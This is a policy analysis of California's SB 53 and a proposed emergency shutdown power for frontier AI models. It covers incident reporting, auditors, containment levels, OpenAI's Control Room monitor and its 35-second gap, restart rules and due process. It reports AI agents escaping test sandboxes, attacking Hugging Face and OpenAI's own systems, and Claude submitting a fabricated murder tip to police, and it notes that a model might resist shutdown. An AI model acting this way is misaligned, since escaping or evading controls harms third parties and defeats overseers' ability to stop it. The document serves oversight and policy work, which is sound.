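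The report can be very short. Under SB 53, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say how many copies of the model are running or whether it can stop them. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but is not required to. Cal OES must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to ask questions about them.

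When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert "an authority" within 24 hours. The authority must be appropriate to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, but it does not have to be Cal OES. The most urgent warning could therefore go to a local police department that had never dealt with an AI company. SB 53 does not require the police to pass the warning on, so Cal OES might not hear of the incident until the 15-day report arrived.

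Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule". The summaries could help officials understand a company before anything goes wrong, but quarterly reports are too infrequent to alert them to an emergency. SB 53 restricts access to the summaries to people with "a specific need to know", so a new shutdown law should make clear that the official who gives the order is one of them.

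SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if that rule does not require any report to California. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes the White House as now requiring disclosure of incidents. If Cal OES accepted such a rule, a developer could comply with California law by reporting incidents only to the federal government. The substitution is a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork under a disclosure law, but a state that might have to shut down a model within hours needs to receive the reports itself.

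The penalties are also weak. The $1 million maximum is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them.

### What the report would change

According to published accounts, the report would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, keep the 24-hour rule for an imminent catastrophic risk, and require developers to report attempted theft of model weights. The theft rule may matter more than the shorter deadline. Once thieves have a working copy, they can run it for as long as they like, so the state's best chance to help is while the attempt is under way.

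State officials would also receive unredacted reports. SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the full versions for five years, but the act does not require them to give the state a copy. The blacked-out pages could explain how a developer secures its models, which officials might need to know in an emergency. But Cal OES would then hold sensitive security details from every leading laboratory in one place, making it an attractive target for hackers.

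Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees would fill only part of the gap, because SB 53 protects only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed strange network traffic might not qualify. The act protects disclosures to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but does not list Cal OES. If Cal OES is to give shutdown orders, the protection should cover anyone at the company who warns the agency directly.

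These changes would bring in many more reports, especially if the state also broadened the definition of an incident. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If five developers each had 80 reportable incidents a year, Cal OES would receive more than one report a day, nearly all about something the developer had already stopped. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that how incident reports are sorted will help determine how well SB 53 works. If Cal OES didn't have enough staff to sort them, a report that warranted an order could sit unread among dozens of others.

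### How the rules would have worked in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out.

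A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face. The attack was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a 48-hour deadline would have started running too late for the state to prevent any of the damage. A shutdown order could still have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests, but it would have been needed only if the company had refused to stop them itself.

OpenAI probably had no duty to tell Cal OES about the attack because, as KQED explains, nobody was killed or injured and the damage was not catastrophic. The law excludes safety evaluations only from its rule on deceptive models, and only when a test is designed to bring out that deception. KQED says the exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. If the agents also deceived the people or systems monitoring them, there is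 a reasonable argument that the company did have to report the attack.

The number of other incidents is in dispute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that there were more than 80 in its testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number the company had disclosed at 28, and other accounts give 27, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, treats every incident as undisclosed. That seems to be a misreading, because the figure in the complaint is a total and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the Hugging Face attack in July. No court has yet tested these allegations, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the incidents.

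Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a state attorney general can't get a full list of incidents with subpoenas, an emergency official is unlikely to get one through an informal request.

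The official might also have to rely on a developer's assurances that it has a problem under control. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The complaint also says that experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If that happened during an emergency, the company's records might be unreliable, and even honest managers could give the state false assurances.

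Anthropic's case involved far less harm but a much longer delay. On the night of 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a Philadelphia police form with a made-up witness account of an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's post. The police email system treated the notification as spam. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until 28 September, when the company found it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

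Anthropic published its account of the false homicide tip on 9 October. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the account also covered other incidents, some involving unsanctioned manipulation of government websites. The police criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) puts the delay at 81 days from the tip or nine days from its discovery. Both figures lead to 7 October, which suggests that Anthropic told the police that day.

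The tip was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and a model as small as Haiku may not count as a frontier model. If the reporting rules had applied, the nine days after Anthropic discovered the tip would have met the current 15-day deadline but missed the proposed 48-hour one. Meeting the shorter deadline would have cut the 81-day delay by seven days. The first 72 days passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so neither deadline would have started.

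### Incidents that nobody notices

Both the current deadline and the proposed one start when a developer discovers an incident, so neither covers incidents the developer fails to detect. They may even discourage developers from looking. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents, file more reports and look worse than a rival that never checks. Anthropic got a week of bad headlines because it went back and checked. If a report could also lead to a shutdown, managers would have one more reason not to search old logs.

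One remedy is to count the reporting deadline from the day a developer should have discovered the incident. Federal health-privacy rules already treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organization knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, Bonta's claim that OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs would matter to the reporting deadline as well as to his lawsuit. The weakness is that lawyers argue about "reasonable diligence" after the fact. The state could use the rule to punish a company that failed to look, but not to learn that a model is currently out of control.

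A statute would do more if it directly required developers to monitor their agents. It could require them to keep complete records of what their agents do during tests, and to review those records within a fixed time whenever a model has internet access. Anthropic has gone further for now by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, it plans to keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". That restriction would not suit every test, since some abilities are hard to measure without the internet, but a developer has a weak case for giving agents internet access if it can't monitor them.

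The state could also make better use of reports from outsiders. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system for 72 days. SB 53 allows members of the public to report incidents, but Cal OES only "may" review their reports, whereas it "shall" review those from developers. A statute could require Cal OES to review a report at once if it comes from a company whose servers are under attack by AI agents. Review of other public reports could remain optional, since many would be mistaken and some would come from cranks. After receiving a company's report, Cal OES could ask each large developer whether the agents were its own. In July, this might have reduced the number of days OpenAI took to make the connection.

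### Auditors and who pays them

SB 53 does not require independent audits, though an auditor might notice a danger that the developer had missed or preferred to ignore. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, says the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis.

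Some developers now bring in evaluators voluntarily. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills. Monitoring at that stage makes sense because OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control happened during testing. But a developer can decide not to invite evaluators back, which is the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described. An auditor who raised an alarm might cost a customer hundreds of millions of dollars, and would probably lose the customer too.

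There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

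The result supports the report's suggestion that the state consider assigning auditors itself. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. If California assigned auditors but let developers negotiate the fee, or never checked the auditors' work, it might see much less improvement. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

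Assigning auditors would also be difficult because so few people are qualified. Since working on the Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. In a field that small, many auditors will have worked for a laboratory or hope to. The state could bar auditors from evaluating a recent employer, but if its rules were too strict, nobody who understood the models would qualify.

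An independent auditor can raise an alarm only if its contract allows it. The published accounts do not specify whether an IVO that found an urgent danger would have to tell the state, or how quickly. A confidentiality agreement could bar it from warning anyone but the developer. Anthropic's October letter proposed that evaluators report serious risks to the attorney general, and reporting to Cal OES would work just as well. A statute should override any contract that prevents such a warning, and it could protect the auditor's fee for the rest of the term so the developer couldn't retaliate by withholding payment. Auditors who visit only occasionally would still miss most incidents as they happened. To catch something like the Philadelphia tip within hours, they would need continuing access to the developer's logs and enough staff to read them.

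### From a report to a decision

Even if a warning reaches Cal OES in time, the official still has to find out which model is involved, where it is running, what it is doing and whether the developer is stopping it. A four-item incident form will not provide this information, and a subpoena is too slow. The shutdown power therefore needs to come with a power to demand specific information within an hour or two, with a named engineer at the company available to explain it. Developers could reasonably ask for strict confidentiality in return, since their answers would include details that would help an attacker.

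The statute should also specify what happens if a developer does not answer. Silence alone should not prove that a model is dangerous, because a company in a crisis may be too busy to reply. But if the state already has other evidence of a serious threat, such as a victim's report or an auditor's warning, the official should be able to treat an unexplained refusal as a sign that the developer "cannot or will not" address it. Otherwise a developer could avoid a shutdown order by telling the state as little as possible.

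## How a model in use would be stopped

The report recommends a risk containment protocol rather than the single off switch suggested by the term "kill switch", which Newsom had asked about. According to published accounts, a developer would need to be able to intervene at four levels: the computing power a model runs on, the agents that use it, access to it inside the company, and its deployment to customers. The protocol would also cover revoking credentials and restricting particular users.

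Anthropic is right that narrower measures work better than a switch for a whole model in most emergencies. If one customer's agents are attacking a bank, the developer can cut off that customer in seconds, and managers might do it without a meeting. A switch can also fail, whereas with several controls, engineers who have lost track of an agent can still take away the chips it depends on.

### The four levels

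Cutting **computing power** means shutting down the servers that run the model, or blocking the model from running on them. The data center's operator, which may be the developer or a cloud company, can do this. Shutting down the servers also stops anything else running on them, including other models and any training in progress. Copies on other servers keep running, and the weights stay on disk, so anyone with access to them can start the model again.

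According to published accounts, the report also gives internet providers and power companies a role, presumably for cases in which a developer refuses to act or has lost control of its systems. An internet provider could disconnect a data center, and a power company could cut off its electricity. Both measures are crude, because a large data center usually has several internet connections, often has generators with a day or more of fuel, and may house hundreds of unrelated businesses. Disconnecting it from the internet would stop a model from reaching outside systems, but could also lock out engineers trying to fix the problem remotely. Both companies would need to know which buildings the model was running in, so the developer would have to keep a current list.

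At the level of **agents**, the developer cancels their sessions and revokes their credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them use email or change a company's code. The model keeps answering everyone else. But the developer can revoke only the credentials it issued. The customer controls others, and if an agent has stolen a password or opened its own account, nobody has a record of those credentials as the agent's.

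**Internal access** covers the employees and research systems that can use a model. The company's security staff can close accounts and halt research jobs without interrupting the public service. This level matters because OpenAI's losses of control in 2026 happened during its own testing, so withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped them.

**Deployment** is the level that customers would notice. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 research paper on what to do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, draws on the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It describes how a developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, turn off a feature, forbid a type of use, or withdraw the model completely. Research inside the company continues unless the developer halts that as well.

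Restricting users works best on businesses whose identity the developer has checked. A criminal who loses one account can open another with a different name and card. A company that blocks people in bulk is also likely to make mistakes. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some customers' accounts, which also affected their subscriptions and credits. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) lists the problem as lasting 2.8 hours in one place and about 17 hours in another.

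### What developers can do now

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers triage, investigation, mitigation and outside reporting. But writing a procedure is much easier than building a control that works, and the most detailed public account of a working control concerns OpenAI's research systems.

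OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A second model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model at work, and either raises an alert or halts the job, depending on the risk.
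2. To halt a job, the monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents anyone from keeping a job running by disabling the control, but it also halts harmless research whenever the control has a fault. The system covers all of OpenAI's research with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

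Thirty-five seconds is very short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. By Attorney General Bonta's account, the July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so stopping the agents instantly instead of in 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on another company's server can keep running.

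OpenAI has also stopped work for longer periods. It paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Ruiz's newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?* says that agents had escaped a test environment and probed government sites. OpenAI now trains its models offline, and a job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

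The September pause is good evidence that a leading developer can halt its most valuable research for eleven days, but weaker evidence that it could withdraw a public service. When OpenAI pauses an internal job, it makes the decision itself and the delay affects its own researchers. Withdrawing a model from the public would disrupt customers the company has never spoken to, including some who reach the model through another company's servers.

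The technical step may be the easier part. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its customer-facing services are more centralized than its research systems and that it can already take a deployment offline. The 35-second figure applies only to research jobs, so ChatGPT might not stop as quickly.

### Who would check that the controls work

According to published accounts, an IVO would test the protocol and a senior executive would certify it. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

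A useful test would measure how long the last copy takes to stop and whether the staff found every copy. Checking that they found every copy is harder, because a developer that has forgotten about a copy will leave it off the list it gives the IVO. The IVO could start a few copies in obscure parts of the company's network, without telling the people running the drill, and see whether those copies are found.

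A developer won't turn off its main product for practice, but it could cut off a small share of its traffic at a quiet hour. Netflix has long used software that shuts down its servers at random during the working day, to make sure the service keeps running without them.

A perfect record in drills provides only limited assurance. If a developer passes 20 drills out of 20, the true failure rate f could still be as high as 14%, the usual 95% confidence limit, found by solving (1 − f)^20 = 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 drills without a failure. A developer could easily run 300 automated tests of one control, but not 300 full exercises with executives, cloud companies and state officials. The calculation also holds only if a drill is as difficult as an emergency, and in a drill everyone already knows whom to call.

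Executive certification addresses a different weakness. Responsibility for a shutdown can be spread over so many teams that nobody is accountable for it. With certification, an engineer who finds a fault can take it to the executive who has to sign. Federal law has required the chief executives of public companies to certify financial reports since 2002 for a similar reason. The signature might carry little legal risk, though. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith, so an executive who relied on a badly designed drill would have a defense. It would help if the certificate had to include the test results and list the systems the test left out.

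The state has no IVOs to do this work yet. Under California's September order, the criteria for them are due by 1 May 2027, and the separate registry of auditors by 1 December. Once the criteria are out, organizations must apply, win approval and carry out the tests, so a verified protocol seems unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Some IVOs might be ready by January 2028, when an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect. An urgency bill passed in the spring would require developers to have their protocols verified before anyone was approved to verify them. To avoid this, the Legislature could temporarily accept tests by evaluators that already work with developers, or have Cal OES staff watch a drill. It could also let the shutdown power take effect before the verification requirement. A state official can order a company to stop a model even if nobody has verified the protocol,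 although the official would have less reason to expect the order to work.

### One order, followed through

Suppose the state orders a developer to stop one of its models everywhere at noon on a Tuesday, and the developer tries to comply.

**The developer's own app** is the simplest place to stop a model. Engineers set the servers to stop sending requests to it, and within minutes users see an error message or get answers from a different model. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same model. A developer may be running several dated versions, a cheaper version trained on the original's output, and versions adapted for particular customers, any of which might have the same fault. An order that gave only the product's name could miss these versions, while an order covering everything derived from the model could shut down products that pose no danger.

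**Cloud companies** sell many of the same models to their own customers. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and deployers, which offer models or applications to users. An order that binds only the developer may not reach the company running the model.

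According to Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock service, Amazon puts a copy of each model in accounts that the model's developer can't enter. Customers like this because the developer can't read their requests, but it also means that the developer has to ask Amazon to turn off the copy. A developer may also need another company's help to restore service. The technology site btw.media describes an OpenAI outage that affected 12 components of the company's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. To fix it, OpenAI had to work with an outside infrastructure provider, which it did not name.

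The delay could be minutes if the two companies have planned for a shutdown, or much longer if Amazon's lawyers first have to decide whether a California order to Anthropic allows Amazon to break its contracts with customers. A statute could make the order binding on hosts as well, although California's authority over servers outside the state would be uncertain. The statute could also require developers to include a right to withdraw the model in their contracts, as *Deployment corrections* recommends for contracts with customers. An IVO that tested a shutdown protocol only on the developer's own servers would not detect delays caused by outside hosts.

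**Agents in a customer's systems** can still cause trouble after the model stops. The model, usually on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, decides what to do next, and the customer's software does it and sends back the result. Stopping the model prevents further decisions but doesn't undo what the software has already done. An agent stopped while moving a company's records between two databases might leave half of them in each. Tasks it scheduled earlier will still run, and its credentials will still work for anyone who has them.

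Some customers' software switches automatically to a rival's model when the first one stops responding. The new model receives the agent's instructions and notes and continues the task. If the danger came from a fault in the original model, the switch may be a good result. If a criminal had set the agent to break into a hospital, the order would only briefly delay the attack, which would continue with the rival's model.

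Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a special error message for emergency shutdowns. Honest customers would have good reason to program their software to respond by halting the agent and suspending its credentials instead of trying another model. Criminals would ignore the message, so developers would also need to warn each other about the accounts and methods they use.

A model might also resist being stopped, which is a reason to keep the controls on systems it can't reach.

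The order has almost no effect on model weights that have already been downloaded or stolen. The developer can stop offering the file, but it can't recall the copies that other people have.

### Weights that the developer no longer controls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of researchers, treats released weights as a distinct problem because nobody can recall them and users can run them where no one is monitoring. *Deployment corrections* excludes openly released models from its recommendations for the same reason. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

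In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate. People who have the weights can also change them. Later in 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a version of Meta's next model. Other people compress a model or combine it with another one, then publish the result under a new name. A search for the original file would miss these versions.

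The size of the largest models is only a modest obstacle to copying and running them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Running it takes a server with about eight high-end chips, which anyone can rent for well under $100 an hour. Few hobbyists would pay that for long, but a criminal gang or foreign intelligence agency could easily afford it.

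An order could still have some effect on a released model. Websites that distribute weights could remove them, and companies that rent out access to popular open models could stop running this one. Most people use a model through such a company because it is convenient, so these steps would cut off many casual users. That might deal with most of a problem caused by careless users, such as a fault that makes agents delete files, but it would do very little to stop a group that wanted the model for an attack, since its members would keep their copy.

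The state therefore has far more influence before release than after it. A law could require developers to assess open weights on the assumption that no shutdown order will ever work on them, or to offer a model as a hosted service for some months before releasing the weights. Months of public use would expose some dangers while the developer could still act, but not all of them, because users of a hosted service can't remove the model's safety training.

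Delaying or blocking the release of a model's weights has drawbacks. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if the state halts the developer's service or the developer goes bankrupt. This independence from the developer makes downloaded models more reliable for users, but also impossible to stop in an emergency. Independent researchers can also study released weights more closely than a hosted model.

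A developer can also gain time to interrupt a theft of model weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them. Thieves could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 44 hours at 50 megabits per second, which might be long enough for someone to notice. The developer could then stop the theft by cutting internal access or the network connection, without taking the model away from customers. Once the thieves have the whole file, the developer and the state can warn likely targets and help them prepare. Shutting down the legitimate service at that point could make things worse, because the people defending those targets may be using it.

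### Harm from the shutdown itself

Accidental outages show what happens when a model suddenly becomes unavailable, though only for short periods. On 3 February 2026, thousands of users lost ChatGPT and the API for nearly three hours, according to *ChatGPT Services Restored Following Global Outage Affecting Thousands* (2026), a report on an AI news site. OpenAI reported that a disruption on 4 March, mostly to the API, lasted about 30 minutes. It also reported that a faulty internal change on 11 December 2024 badly degraded or stopped all its services for more than four hours. A ten-day shutdown would last about 80 times as long as the February outage.

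These reports record when the service failed and returned, but little about what happened to its users. As btw.media notes, a company's notice that its service has recovered does not show how many customers' systems stopped safely, carried on without a check they needed, or quietly switched to a worse model. A hospital would care much more about those differences than about the length of the outage.

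The best measurement of a sudden loss of AI comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block. This suggests many users adapt quickly. But in 2023 people mostly used ChatGPT to help with work they could still do themselves. A business that has since handed whole tasks to agents may no longer have staff who know how to do them.

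An ordinary software failure gives a better idea of the risk to **hospitals**. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers later found signs of disruption at roughly a third of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check. Losing an AI model would usually be less severe, since doctors could type their own notes and read their own scans. It would be dangerous mainly where a hospital had cut staff because of the model, or where software used the model's answers without anyone knowing.

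In power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, a shutdown could also interrupt an action partway through, which can be worse than taking no action. Software that controls physical equipment should never depend on a remote model to reach a safe state. A shutdown law would give regulators a reason to check for this dependence, although an ordinary outage could cause the same kind of accident and is much more likely than a shutdown order.

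The hardest case is cyber defense. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage because AI can help them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally powerful tools. OpenAI sells those tools, so it has an interest in this argument. If the state halts a model during a cyberattack, defenders who obey lose it at once, while attackers can keep using a stolen copy or another company's model. This problem exists even if the advantage OpenAI describes is small. Before deciding to stop a model during an attack, an official should ask who is using it on each side.

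### Reducing the harm

The simplest way to limit the disruption from a shutdown is to disable only some of the model's functions. A developer could turn off a model's internet access and its ability to run programs while still letting people ask it questions. That would remove most of the danger from runaway agents and keep the hospital's note-taking software working. It would not stop a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon. The sensible restriction in that case is on answers about biology.

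A developer could also exempt critical users by preparing a list of hospitals, emergency services and security teams that would keep access when others lost it. Such a list would attract criminals, who might steal a hospital's password to get a model that nobody else could use. The exemption should therefore cover a narrow use, such as summarizing patient records, instead of everything the hospital's account can do. It should also end if the fault affects that use.

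Some users need warning of a shutdown more than they need an exemption from it. An hour's notice would let a utility switch to manual control or let a bank finish its transfers. But a public warning would also reach the people the state is trying to stop, who could spend the hour copying data. Developers could keep emergency contacts for critical users and warn them privately when the danger allows it. If agents are already attacking someone, the danger would not allow a warning, and critical users would have to rely on their plans for an ordinary outage.

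Falling back to an older model would spare most users a complete loss of service. Developers often keep earlier versions running for months, so the software already exists. But an older model may have the same fault, especially if the developer trained both in a similar way, and customers may have tested their systems only with the new one. The developer should tell customers about the switch so that a hospital, for example, can decide whether the older model is good enough. The developer also needs enough computing power to run the older model for everyone. Rivals may not have the capacity to take on the extra customers either. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity both went down shortly after a ChatGPT outage. Journalists suspected that displaced ChatGPT users had overloaded them, though none of the companies confirmed it.

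A protocol could settle most of this in advance by naming a fallback for each major product and recording whether the developer has tested it under full load. The official would then choose among prepared options instead of designing one during an emergency.

### Starting the model again

The published accounts do not set out what a developer would have to show before restarting a halted model. OpenAI's handling of one internal model, described by IT Brief New Zealand, offers a starting point. The model could work for long periods on open-ended tasks, including mathematics, and it kept probing its surroundings after reaching a restriction, where earlier systems tended to stop. OpenAI halted access and turned the incidents into new tests, then worked on the model's behavior over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before bringing the model back for restricted use.

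That order of work is sensible, but tests based on past incidents mainly show that a model no longer makes the same mistakes. For example, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the July attack and announced new security measures, but by 20 September it had to stop again because another model had reached the internet. The second failure may have had a different cause, and the first pause covered only part of the company's training. Still, if a state official had approved the first restart, the second failure would have raised doubts about that decision.

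During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of complete, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries is difficult. If California required a full safety case before every restart, a ten-day emergency could easily become a ban lasting months.

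A more practical rule would tie the conditions to the reason for the order. If the model had been attacking other companies' computers, for example, the developer might have to:

- explain how the attack happened, or, if it can't, accept limits that would prevent a repeat whatever the cause
- let an outside evaluator reproduce the failure on the old version and try to reproduce it on the repaired one
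- show that its monitoring would now detect the same behavior within a stated time
- account for all the copies that were running when the order arrived

The second condition requires an exception to the shutdown order. Engineers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, so an order that banned all use would also prevent them from fixing it. The order should allow testing on isolated machines, with limits on who can take part.

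A restart can also take much longer than a shutdown for technical reasons. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI's services returned at different times, with the API last to recover fully. OpenAI found that its June 2025 outage lasted longer because it lacked emergency tools for reconnecting servers that had lost their network connections. When a service returns, customers' software may send all its delayed requests at once and overload it again. Agents that were stopped mid-task may also resume automatically, using information ten days old. The developer should cancel those tasks first, then restore access in stages, beginning with a small share of users and the narrow uses that hospitals and other critical services depend on.

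## Court review after the shutdown

According to published accounts, a shutdown order would last "pending judicial review", and the developer could ask a court to suspend it after stopping the model. Under a corrective-action order, the model would keep running during the court challenge, and the developer would have to make the fix only if the challenge failed.

A shutdown "pending judicial review" could last until a judge first looks at the order or until the last appeal is over. In the first case, a wrongly halted model could be back within days. In the second, it could be off for a year or more, by which time it would be obsolete. The phrase also doesn't specify what happens if the developer never sues. No review would then be pending, so the order might lapse or last indefinitely.

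The difference between the two orders also gives officials a reason to call an ordinary problem an emergency if they expect a corrective-action order to spend months in court. Only a quick review of the shutdown order would discourage this.

### When a state can act before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Companies count as persons for this purpose. Procedural due process concerns how the government makes a decision. It normally requires notice and a chance to be heard by someone neutral before the government takes anything away. The Supreme Court has long allowed an exception for emergencies.

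The classic case is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had rotted, and when the storage company refused to hand them over, the city blocked its deliveries. The company argued there was no emergency, because the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months in cold storage. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing, and left legislatures largely free to decide when a hearing had to come first. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food was bad.

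In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed federal officials to seize a food supplement before any hearing, because the company would get a full hearing in the court case that followed. Officials had made 11 seizures because a booklet sold with the supplement was misleading, although nobody claimed the supplement was harmful. If the government can seize a harmless product to protect buyers' money, it can surely halt a model to prevent mass casualties.

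The state's duties after a shutdown matter more for California. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, since the test gave it good grounds. But the law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterwards to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning it was a mistake. The Court held that this violated due process.

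The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to close a surface mine immediately if a violation created an imminent danger to the public. When mine operators pointed to closure orders that the government had later overturned, the Court replied that some errors occur in any regulatory program and that the question was whether the procedure was adequate. It upheld the law, noting that its standards were specific enough to control inspectors and that operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

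These cases support the report's basic sequence of shutdown followed by court review well, but its weak point is that it sets no deadline for the review. A California statute that said only "pending judicial review" would look more like the racing law than the mining law, even if its trigger were perfectly drafted.

### Weighing a shutdown order

Courts decide how much process is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. Eldridge lost, partly because he could respond in writing before the benefits stopped and would receive the missed payments if he won later.

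The **private interest** here is very large. Halting everything Anthropic sells would cost it about $185 million a day in revenue, and customers who moved to a rival might never return. Unlike Eldridge, the company would probably recover none of its losses if it won. But a large developer can survive a few days' loss more easily than someone who lives on disability payments.

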